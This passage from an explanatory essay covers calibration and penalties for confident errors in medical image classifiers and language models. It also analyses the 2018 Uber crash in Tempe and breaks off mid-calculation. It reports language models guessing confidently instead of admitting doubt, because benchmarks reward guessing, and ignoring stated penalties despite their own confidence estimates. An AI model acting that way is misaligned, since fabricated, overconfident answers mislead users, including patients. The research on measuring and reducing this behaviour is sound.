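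Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues trained networks on four collections of ordinary photographs and compared Socrates Loss with log loss and six other training methods. On CIFAR-100 with the VGG-16 network, Socrates Loss had the lowest ECE, at 3.5 points, compared with 7.5 for focal loss and 13.2 for log loss. Its accuracy was 71.3%, slightly below the 72.1% of log loss. On house numbers, log loss was better calibrated, with an ECE of 1.6 points compared with 2.5 for Socrates Loss.

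The uncertainty penalty in Socrates Loss may contribute less than its prominence in the design suggests. Removing it by keeping t at 1 raised the final ECE on the CIFAR-100 validation images only from 3.3 to 3.4 points and barely affected accuracy. Removing the focal term by setting γ = 0 raised the ECE to 11.9. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues prefer to keep the penalty because calibration fluctuated more during training without it, but most of the improvement in this test came from the focal term. Socrates Loss therefore needs the same calibration checks as focal loss.

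### Risk-Calibrated Learning

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Learning*, multiply log loss by a figure from a matrix of clinical severity. The matrix uses the network's current top answer:

| Network's current answer | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Right, or wrong within the same group (benign or malignant) | 1 |
| Malignant when the tissue is benign | 5 |
| Benign when the tissue is malignant | 20 |

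If the classifier assigns a probability of 10% to the true category, the log loss is 2.30. The total loss is 2.30 for confusing two benign conditions, 11.5 for a false alarm and 46 for a missed cancer. The penalty therefore depends on both the classifier's confidence and the type of error.

The multiplier also distorts the probabilities. Suppose there are only two categories and a cancer has a stated probability of 51%. The network's answer is right, and the loss is 0.67. At 49% the answer becomes wrong, the multiplier rises to 20 and the loss jumps to 14.3. Working through the expected loss gives these best reports:

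| True chance of malignancy | Report with the lowest expected loss |
|---|---|
| 2% | 29% |
| 10% | just below 50% |
| 30% | just above 50% |
| 90% | 64% |

For any true chance between about 5% and 83%, the classifier minimises its expected loss by reporting a probability close to 50%. This probability crosses from just below 50% to just above it when the true chance is 17%, so the multipliers make the decision cautious. But a doctor can no longer use the reported probability to distinguish a 20% risk from an 80% one. Networks with more categories and limited training data may not reach this minimum loss, and the paper does not report their calibration.

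The tests covered brain scans, photographs of skin lesions, and microscope images of breast and prostate tissue. They used two standard network designs, a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer (ViT). The main baseline was focal loss.

| Images and network | Cancers missed, focal loss | Cancers missed, risk-calibrated | Accuracy, focal loss | Accuracy, risk-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, ResNet-50 | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
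| Brain, ViT | 0.20% | 0.10% | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| Breast, ResNet-50 | 2.95% | 2.36% | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| Breast, ViT | 0.89% | 0.59% | 54.8% | 47.8% |
| Prostate, ResNet-50 | 9.07% | 6.23% | 63.6% | 69.3% |
| Prostate, ViT | 10.69% | 0.81% | 71.1% | 57.8% |
| Skin, ResNet-50 | 39.41% | 18.24% | 80.9% | 76.1% |
| Skin, ViT | 43.32% | 24.10% | 76.3% | 69.0% |

For brain scans, "cancers missed" means tumours of any kind. The largest relative improvement, 92.4%, was for prostate images with the ViT, but accuracy fell by 13 points. Some of the other percentages may be based on very few images. For example, the breast figures would be consistent with missed cancers falling from ten to eight with one network and from three to two with the other.

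On skin lesions with the ResNet-50, missed cancers fell from 121 to 56 and false alarms rose from 176 to 252. That would be a good trade under the paper's penalties. However, the paper also reports that mistakes within a group stayed at around 110, which would leave total errors almost unchanged. That does not fit the nearly five-point fall in accuracy, so the true number of extra errors may be higher than these counts suggest.

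The multipliers also need tuning. With a multiplier of 1 for false alarms and 20 for missed cancers, the network missed 3.6% of skin cancers, but Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates report that it called most lesions malignant. With both multipliers at 10, it missed 32.6%.

The main designs differ in what they penalise:

| Design | Penalty grows with confidence | Penalty depends on type of error |
|---|---|---|
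| Focal loss | Yes | No |
| Fragility Index | Yes, through the size of ranking errors | Only in an optional weighted version |
| Socrates Loss | Yes | No |
| Risk-Calibrated Learning | Yes, through log loss | Yes |

### Confidence on unfamiliar images

All these losses are averages over training images, so even a very low training loss does not directly limit a network's output for a new image.

Even with the fragility method's limit on weights, the maximum possible confidence depends on the image. In the two-category example, the limit capped confidence at 95.3% for a feature vector of a given length. If an unfamiliar image produced a vector twice as long, the cap would rise to 99.8%. The method restricts how quickly confidence can grow but cannot ensure that it stays low on unfamiliar images.

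Cui and colleagues tested their method with wrong labels in the training data, using records of 918 patients, some with heart disease. They flipped a share of the training labels at random, left the test labels correct, and repeated the experiment over 100 random splits of the data. The fragility models had similar accuracy and AUC to ordinarily trained models and generally a lower Fragility Index. When many labels were wrong, the version that limits weights also had the highest AUC, but in tests with more categories it could become too cautious and fit the data poorly.

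The limit on weights explains some of this resilience. If the gap between any two scores is at most 3, flipping one label can change the loss on that case by at most 3, so flipping 10% of labels can change a model's average loss by at most 0.3. A network without this limit can have a far higher loss on a single wrong label.

But the test patients came from the same source as the training patients, so this is evidence about bad labels, not unfamiliar patients. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that overconfidence can become more visible on corrupted or altered images, and Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues say it is an open question how Socrates Loss behaves on shifted or unfamiliar inputs. A safety claim for any of these methods would need a test on such images, with confidence reported separately for the images the network misclassified.

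### A penalty in training or a threshold afterwards

The simpler course is to leave the training loss alone and deal with confidence later:

1. Train the network with log loss.
2. Fit a temperature on spare labelled images to correct its probabilities.
3. Set the thresholds from the costs.

Suppose a human review carries a penalty of 1, a false alarm 4 and a missed disease 8, and the reviewer makes no mistakes. The system then minimises the expected penalty by automatically labelling a patient "healthy" when the calibrated probability of disease is below 12.5% and "ill" when it is above 75%, and referring the patient for review in between. If the hospital later raises the penalty for a missed disease to 40, it can move the lower threshold to 2.5% without retraining the network, whereas Risk-Calibrated Learning requires retraining when a penalty changes.

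Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues provide a direct comparison between a training-time penalty and calibration afterwards:

| Images and network | ECE, log loss | ECE, log loss with temperature scaling | ECE, Socrates Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 9.1 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| House numbers, VGG-16 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Food, ResNet-34 | 7.3 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 13.2 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 10.2 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
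| CIFAR-100, ViT | 16.4 | 1.8 | 4.1 |

Temperature scaling removes well over half of the calibration error on four of the six rows and nearly half on CIFAR-10, but makes no difference on house numbers. Neither approach is better on every dataset. When Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues applied temperature scaling to networks trained with Socrates Loss, calibration got worse every time, and the ECE on food images rose from 0.8 to 7.3 points. They attribute this to temperature scaling being designed for overconfident networks. But a temperature below 1 can correct underconfidence by making probabilities more extreme, and a temperature of exactly 1 would have changed nothing. The fitting procedure may therefore be partly at fault, and the comparison may understate how well temperature scaling can work.

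The case for training-time penalties is stronger when overfitting has damaged the model's ranking of cases, which neither temperature scaling nor a threshold can repair in a two-category test. Cui and colleagues examined this in a simulated clinic, using the heart records with 20% of the training labels flipped. Cases with intermediate probabilities went to a human at a cost of 1. A false alarm cost 4, 8 or 12, and a missed disease cost two to ten times as much as a false alarm. Each model got its own pair of thresholds, chosen on spare data to minimise cost.

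One of the two fragility models had the lowest average cost at almost every setting, and both beat ordinary training at every setting. Recalibrating the other models would probably not have closed the gap, because thresholds fitted to each model's own scores already correct for any distortion that keeps the patients in the same order. The fragility models most likely did better because they ranked patients more accurately. Their advantage may be smaller with cleaner labels. The clinic also assumed a fixed cost for every review, whatever the reviewer decided.

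Calibrating a network after training also needs spare labelled images, which can be scarce in medicine. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that the calibration does not carry over when engineers adapt the network to a new task, because the correction is not part of the network's weights.

Risk-Calibrated Learning has not yet been compared with a simpler alternative, which is to change the rule for flagging a lesion. The networks that missed about 40% of skin cancers chose the most probable category, which is the wrong rule when a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates could have taken the network trained with log loss, added up its probabilities for the malignant categories and flagged any lesion whose total was above 17%. If that caught as many cancers as Risk-Calibrated Learning with no more false alarms, a hospital could have the same safety and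 keep probabilities that its doctors can use.

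## Language models that may answer "I don't know"

An image classifier gives a probability for every category, so a hospital can set a threshold and send doubtful cases to a doctor. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, answers in sentences, and "I don't know" is one of the sentences it could write. Whether it does depends on what its developers rewarded in training and how the user words the question. People already use language models to classify, for example to diagnose from scans, so the question of how heavily to penalise a wrong answer compared with an admission of doubt applies to them too.

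### Why tests reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that developers have been rewarding models for guessing rather than for admitting uncertainty. Three of the four work at OpenAI. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible but false statement. For example, when they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

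The first half of their argument explains where such errors come from. Developers first train a model to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues compare this with the task of labelling statements valid or invalid. Any language model can be used for this task by labelling a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above some cut-off. They prove that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier, as long as there are far more ways to be wrong than right and the model is reasonably calibrated. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a classifier cannot tell a true one from a false one unless the training text contained it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the researchers expect the model to state false birthdays for at least 20% of people.

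Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. The second half of the argument is that this does not teach models to admit doubt, because most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess can only help. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a one in four chance of guessing each of the others. One model answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses all 40, gets 10 right and 30 wrong on average, and scores about 70. A company that wants to top the rankings will prefer the second model.

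### Stating a confidence target

Kalai and colleagues propose instructing the model in each question to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The tester uses the break-even formula in reverse, picking the threshold first and deriving the penalty from it.

With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, while one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. The guessing model above would score 70 − 30 × 3 = −20, and the honest one would still score 60. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this target, but its own formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2 the break-even confidence would be 67%, so a model could gain by ignoring the instruction and answering at 70%.)

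Older hallucination tests also subtracted points for errors, but most did not tell the model how many. Kalai and colleagues argue that stating the penalty makes the comparison fairer. Without that information, a cautious model scores best under a heavy penalty and a bolder one under a light penalty, and no model can be best under both unless it is always right. Including the penalty in the question lets a single model adapt to each one.

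A tester can check whether a model follows a confidence target by asking it the same questions with targets of, say, 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. At a target of 0.9, at least 90% of the answers it gives should be right, and it should abstain more often than at 0.5. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, which doesn't require the model to state a probability.

### Ten popular tests, and some objections

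Kalai and colleagues checked how common right-or-wrong marking is among ten tests that are widely used or appear in influential rankings. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". They include GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (2,500 very hard questions from dozens of fields).

The tenth, WildBench, uses another language model to grade replies to real users from 1 to 10. Even there, admitting uncertainty may score lower than making factual errors. The grading instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user, which would probably include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors.

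HLE reports calibration error alongside accuracy, and most models had a calibration error above 70%. Kalai and colleagues reply that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration error of 0.

Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more tests for hallucination won't help much while nearly all the tests that developers compete on still reward guessing. They want the penalties in the well-known tests themselves. They also argue that giving models access to a search engine doesn't solve the problem, because a model whose search finds nothing still gains by guessing.

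The choice of target is another weakness. Ideally the penalty would match the harm an error does in real use, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the user. They would accept somewhat arbitrary or even random targets, as long as they appear in the question. That seems reasonable for comparing models, but it doesn't help a hospital that must choose one target for its patients.

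*Why OpenAI's Solution to AI Hallucinations Would Kill ChatGPT Tomorrow* (Wei Xing, 2025) argues that users would abandon a chatbot that declined even 30% of their questions. Xing may well be right about casual users, but the proposal doesn't require every product to be cautious. A company could set the confidence target to 0 for pub quizzes, so that the model gives its best guess, and set it higher for drug doses.

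Kalai and colleagues concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. A biography counts as wrong whether it has one wrong date or ten, and a reply can also express doubt by hedging, leaving out a detail or asking a question. The penalty is also the same for a wrong diagnosis as for a wrong birthday.

### A test that subtracts for errors

One test that does penalise wrong answers comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. The model has no search engine, and the instructions tell it that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another language model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The score is

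100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

so it runs from −100 to 100, and partial answers and abstentions count as 0. The penalty equals the reward, as in RadLE 2.0, which makes the break-even confidence 50%. The instructions don't state the penalty, so the model has to guess how cautious to be.

In the first results, from November 2025, the ranking by net score differed sharply from the ranking by accuracy. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate, each answering 39% of the questions correctly. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% correctly but had the highest net score, 4.8. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it did not get right, which works out to a net score of about −10. The much smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, but it abstained often enough to score about −6 and rank above GPT-5.

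Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a program that refused every question would have ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues call their penalty harsh for this reason and suggest that a later version could halve it, which would lower the break-even confidence to 33%. From a safety point of view, the existing penalty is already mild, because a model still gains on average by giving an answer that is nearly as likely to be wrong as right. Reporting coverage next to the score would be a better way to deal with the high rank of a program that always refuses.

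Scores have risen a lot since then. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out the questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first on this version with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the two leaders' results. Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and 22% incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly and about 5% incorrectly, and gave no answer or only a partial one to more than a third. The table shows how the two would compare under other penalties if their answers stayed the same.

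| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 68 | 59 |
| 1 (the published score) | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | −130 | 17 |

The leader changes at a penalty of about half a point. At a penalty of 9, which corresponds to a target of 90%, a program that refused every question would easily beat Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 might have abstained more if the instructions had mentioned such a penalty.

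A low hallucination rate does not guarantee a high net score either. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the page: it gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it did not get right. But its net score is outside the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

Kalai and colleagues wanted penalties in the tests that developers care about most, and this has partly happened. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience is one of nine tests in the company's main index. Raschka reports on his website that accuracy on the test makes up 10% of the index and the rate of avoiding hallucinations makes up 5%.

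Splitting the score in this way can raise a model's hallucination rate when it learns a right answer. Take a model with 68 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 abstentions. Its hallucination rate is 22/32, or 69%. If it learns the answer to a question on which it used to abstain, the rate rises to 22/31, or 71%, although it makes no more errors. With those weights, the higher hallucination rate cancels the whole gain in accuracy. The net score doesn't have this problem, because an extra right answer always raises it.

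### What happens when the prompt announces the penalty

AA-Omniscience leaves open whether a model would become more careful if it knew the penalty. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this on ten models, mostly small or fast ones from 2025 such as GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. They used three sets of questions:

- GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems
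- GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA
- HLE.

Wang and colleagues told the model in the prompt that a right answer would score 1, "ABSTAIN" would score 0 and a wrong answer would lose a stated number of points, which they varied up to 100. They also asked it to state its confidence as a number. They used all of GPQA Diamond and 128 questions from each of the other two sets, and asked every question at each penalty.

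To maximise its score, a model should answer nearly every question at a penalty of 0.1, where the break-even confidence is 9%. At a penalty of 10 it should answer only if it is at least 91% confident, and at 100 only if it is at least 99% confident. However, the models answered almost every HLE question at every penalty, and their stated confidence stayed the same. Stable confidence is appropriate, since the penalty doesn't change how likely an answer is to be right, but the models should have answered fewer questions as the penalty rose.

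Wang and colleagues measured the damage in two main ways. Policy consistency is how often the decision to answer or abstain agrees with the model's stated confidence. For example, answering at a stated confidence of 70% is inconsistent when the penalty is 10. Normalised utility is the average score divided by (1 + penalty), which makes results at different penalties comparable. It equals the share of questions answered divided by (1 + penalty), minus the share answered wrongly. At high penalties the first term is close to zero, so a utility of −0.5 means the model got at least half of all the questions wrong.

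They then calculated how the models would have scored if a simple program had withheld every answer whose stated confidence was below the break-even point. These are the results for six of the models on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. A program that always abstained would score 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Utility, model's own decisions | Utility, with the threshold applied |
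|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next (reasoning) | 94% | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

Applying the threshold improved every model's utility on HLE, usually by a lot. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 51%, yet it answered under penalties so high that it should have abstained even at 90% confidence.

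Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. The failure to act is well supported, but the HLE results are weak evidence that models have this information. All ten models still scored below zero with the threshold applied, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Their stated confidence was badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error between 0.47 and 0.85. Much of the improvement came from answering fewer questions.

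On GPQA, GPT-5-nano's confidence almost never reached the threshold at the high penalties, so the rule withheld nearly every answer and raised the model's utility from −0.274 to 0.000, the same as always abstaining. Two other models provide the best evidence that stated confidence is informative. On the same questions, applying the threshold raised Gemini-3-Flash's utility from −0.063 to +0.007 and GPT-5-mini's from −0.181 to +0.007. These gains over always abstaining are small, but even a perfect model could reach only 0.09 at a penalty of 10, and less at higher penalties.

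High policy consistency can also result from overconfidence. Gemini-2.5-Flash has the highest policy consistency in the table because it is overconfident, but it has the worst utility once the threshold applies. A model that always claimed 100% confidence and answered every question would be perfectly consistent.

The threshold can be harmful when a model is under-confident. GPT-5-nano answered about 97% of the school mathematics problems correctly, but its stated confidence averaged only 81%. The threshold therefore withheld many correct answers, and the model's utility across all penalties fell slightly, from 0.434 to 0.425.

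### How far the experiment counts against confidence targets

In a second version of the prompt, Wang and colleagues told the models to consider their confidence and abstain if it was too low. This changed almost nothing. Designers can therefore expect little from describing penalties in the prompt, at least with models like these.

The experiment does not quite test what Kalai and colleagues proposed, though. Their instruction gives the model a confidence threshold, such as 75%, while the models here saw only the penalty and had to work out the threshold. Both prompts also told the model to "provide your best answer", which discourages abstaining. A prompt that gave the threshold and left out that phrase could have worked better.

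Kalai and colleagues argue that developers train models to do well on popular tests, so if those tests stated penalties, later models would learn to respond to them. They did not expect an instruction alone to change existing models. Their argument would predict that models ignore penalties after years of right-or-wrong marking, as these ten did. Whether training on the new marking would fix this is a separate question.

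In the meantime, an engineer can have ordinary software, rather than the model, apply the threshold. This works at any penalty without further training, but it depends on how accurate the model's stated confidence is. On HLE, software using Gemini-2.5-Flash's stated confidence would still have let through far too many wrong answers.

### The wording of the option to abstain

The wording of the abstention option also matters. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on two collections of medical examination questions and a set of difficult real cases published by the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA).

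They removed the right answer from each multiple-choice question and put one of three options in its place: "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". The remaining options were all wrong, so a careful model should always have picked the replacement. With three wrong options left, a random choice would pick it 25% of the time. On the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 did so at these rates:

| Wording of the option | Share of cases in which GPT-5.2 chose it |
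|---|---|
| "None of the Above" | just over 50% |
| "I don't know" | 25% |
| "I need assistance" | 20% |

One of the strongest models in the study chose an option admitting ignorance no more often than chance, and an option asking for help less often than chance. On average across all the models and all three sources, the models also asked for help less often than they admitted ignorance. When the only alternative was one wrong answer, so that chance was 50%, they asked for help in 36% of cases.

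Guo and colleagues treat the three options as different ways of declining to give a wrong diagnosis. The effect on the patient is similar in practice, but the options don't mean the same thing. A doctor who can see that every listed diagnosis is wrong has good reason to choose "None of the Above" and no reason to choose "I don't know". Part of the fall from 50% to 25% may therefore be a reasonable response to the wording, though the wording doesn't justify the wrong diagnoses that the models chose instead.

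Right-or-wrong marking could be another cause, because "None of the Above" is often the correct answer in an exam, while "I don't know" almost never earns a mark. Guo and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits Kalai and colleagues' argument well.

Guo and colleagues define the humility deficit as the rate at which a model finds the right answer when it is present, minus the rate at which the model abstains when that answer is absent. On the JAMA cases, the deficit generally grew with model size within the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, because accuracy improved faster than abstention. Asking the models to reason step by step raised abstention by between 2.4 and 8.5 percentage points on average, depending on the source of the questions, which reduced the deficit but did not eliminate it.

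They also report that just adding "I don't know" to the options can increase the number of wrong answers. A hospital therefore can't assume that adding the option makes a model safer. It needs to test the exact wording both on cases where the right answer is among the options and on cases where it is missing, because a model that always abstained would get a perfect score if tested only on cases where it is missing.

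### Training with a reward for abstaining

If instructions have little effect, developers can change what they reward in training. Many language models are now trained with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a grader gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it has the same fault as the tests.

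*TruthRL* (2025) instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It compares the reward for each attempt at a question with the average for the group of attempts. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, six wrong and two "I don't know". Under the usual reward all eight score 0, so the model learns nothing from them. With three values the average is −0.75, so the two abstentions are above average and become more likely. The paper reports that false answers fell by more than a quarter compared with ordinary right-or-wrong training.

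Some right answers disappear as well. The break-even confidence is 50%, so the ideal model under this reward abstains on a question it would get right 40% of the time. Imagine a model that faces 400 questions, with a 95% chance of being right on 100 of them, 60% on the next 100, 40% on the next and 5% on the last. If it learned each reward perfectly, it would behave like this:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage |
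|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 155 | 45 | 200 | 50% |
| 9 | 95 | 5 | 300 | 25% |

Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 1 loses 45 right answers and avoids 155 wrong ones, which most users would accept. Raising it from 1 to 9 loses another 60 right answers and avoids another 40 wrong ones, which may suit a hospital but not other users. Whoever trains the model has to choose the penalty, because training fixes the threshold for every user.

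### Training with a reward for stated confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) lets the user set the threshold. The model gives an answer and a confidence, q. Its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the confidence. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q².

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
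|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 |

At 100% confidence the rewards match TruthRL's for right and wrong answers, and at 0% they match its reward for abstaining. In the rows between, a wrong answer loses more reward as confidence rises, which makes this a full confidence penalty. Because the Brier score is proper, the model maximises its expected reward by reporting its true probability of being right, p, and that expected reward is p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing its most probable answer.

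A reward for calibration alone would not have that property. If the reward were minus the Brier score, an answer with a 70% chance of being right, given with 70% confidence, would average −0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score 0. A model that always gave such wrong answers would be perfectly calibrated but useless, which is the problem Kalai and colleagues warned about. Damani and colleagues prove that their combined reward avoids this problem, and that it would still do so with any other proper scoring rule that has an upper limit.

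Log loss has no maximum penalty, so using it in place of the Brier score brings the fault back. An answer with a 27% chance of being right would have an expected reward of −0.31 even with honest confidence, so a nonsense answer given with 0% confidence would again score better. The same is true of any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. The unlimited penalty makes log loss attractive for grading predictions of rare disasters, but it is a drawback here because the model chooses which answer to give as well as how confident to be.

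The Brier score has the opposite weakness near certainty. A model that reports 99.9% when the true probability is 99% loses less than 0.0001 in expected reward, so training will do little to correct the error.

Damani and colleagues report that their reward cut calibration error several-fold on the kind of questions used in training, with almost no loss of accuracy. Ordinary right-or-wrong training made calibration worse on unfamiliar kinds of questions. The new reward improved calibration on those questions too, but considerable error remained, so a hospital would still have to check the model's calibration on the hospital's own cases.

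The two rewards also affect coverage differently. A model trained by the method of Damani and colleagues gains nothing by abstaining, because even a poor answer earns p², which is never below zero, so its coverage is 100% until someone applies a threshold. If the imaginary model with 400 questions had perfect confidence estimates, its user could choose any row of that table without retraining it. TruthRL's model abstains without a threshold, which is safer where nobody will read a confidence figure, but its user can't easily recover the answers it withheld.

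Later findings by Wang and colleagues suggest that accurate confidence alone will not lead to good decisions. In all ten models they tested, the stated confidence and the decision to answer were largely separate, though none of these models was trained with either reward. A developer who trains only the confidence should probably leave the decision to outside software. One who wants the model to respond to a stated target should train it on many different targets and reward it according to each.

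## When doubt has to be acted on: the Tempe crash and breast screening

If software withholds a language model's doubtful answer, the user can look elsewhere, but a car travelling at 44 mph keeps going if it does nothing while its classifier is in doubt. The case for penalising confident errors more heavily assumes that a doubtful answer leads to a check, and that someone or something can complete it in time. Both assumptions failed in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and a pedestrian died. They hold much better in breast screening, where a doubtful X-ray can wait for a radiologist.

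### The last six seconds

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted the car with experimental driving software, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

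ATG's software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from the way such objects usually move and from the positions it had recorded. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software stopped using those positions whenever the label changed. The software had no expected movement for an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was already in the car's way.

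The last column below gives the steady braking that would have stopped the car before the point of impact. It is not in the NTSB's timeline, but was calculated from the recorded speeds and distances.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Braking needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 1.8 |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | 2.0 |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | 2.5 |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 2.7 |
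| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | 2.8 to 4 |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | 4 |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | 4 |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | 7 |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 8 |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. At 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency for the first time. ATG defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second. This gave it time to verify the hazard and look for another path, and gave the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded to warn her.

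The one-second delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. ATG had designed the software to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision completely, and by then hard braking could not. The software instead sounded an alert and began a plan to slow the car gradually. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

### Doubt that the software threw away

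The timeline contains labels but no probabilities, so it does not show how confident the classifier was at any moment. But the classifier labelled the same object as a vehicle, a bicycle and something unknown within four seconds, which was itself a sign of doubt. Under the software's planning rules, this doubt led to inaction. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the evidence that something was moving steadily towards the car's lane. When the label was "other", the software's closest equivalent to "I don't know", it predicted that the object would stay where it was.

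A better-calibrated classifier might therefore have changed little. Suppose that 2.6 seconds before impact it had reported a 40% chance that the object was a vehicle, a 30% chance that it was a bicycle and a 30% chance that it was something unknown. If vehicles and bicycles in the next lane enter the car's lane 5% of the time and unknown objects do so 50% of the time, the chance of a conflict is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 18.5%. That is easily enough to justify slowing down, but a planner that acts only on the most probable label would treat the object as a vehicle and ignore the other possibilities.

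The pedestrian's position would also have been useful without a label. After the crash, ATG changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, and to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. One passage of the NTSB report suggests the missing crosswalk was also why the software never labelled her a pedestrian. This is unlikely given the report's description of the software, in which crosswalks affected the path the software predicted for pedestrians, not whether it recognised them.

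Acting on doubt early would also have required much gentler braking. At first detection, braking at 1.8 m/s² would have been enough to stop, about a fifth of the roughly 9 m/s² the car could manage on that road. A pilot who loses guidance can fly a missed approach at any point in the descent, but the car's only comparable option was to slow down, which became less effective with every tenth of a second of delay.

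### A charge for needless caution

ATG told investigators that it had added the one-second suppression because of false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The worry was legitimate, because a car that often brakes needlessly is likely to be hit from behind. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, ATG's cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The count does not show how many of those test cars had braked needlessly.

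The suppression was a very blunt way to limit false alarms. If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as a needless emergency stop, and braking would prevent the collision, braking is worthwhile once the chance of a real collision exceeds 1 in 1,001. During the one-second suppression, no probability was high enough to trigger hard braking. The rule that applied afterward was just as blunt, because it did not count the benefit of hitting someone at a lower speed.

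A rough calculation shows how much these design choices mattered. It assumes that the car started braking harder 1.2 seconds before impact, up to 7 m/s², on top of the mild braking already under way for a planned turn.

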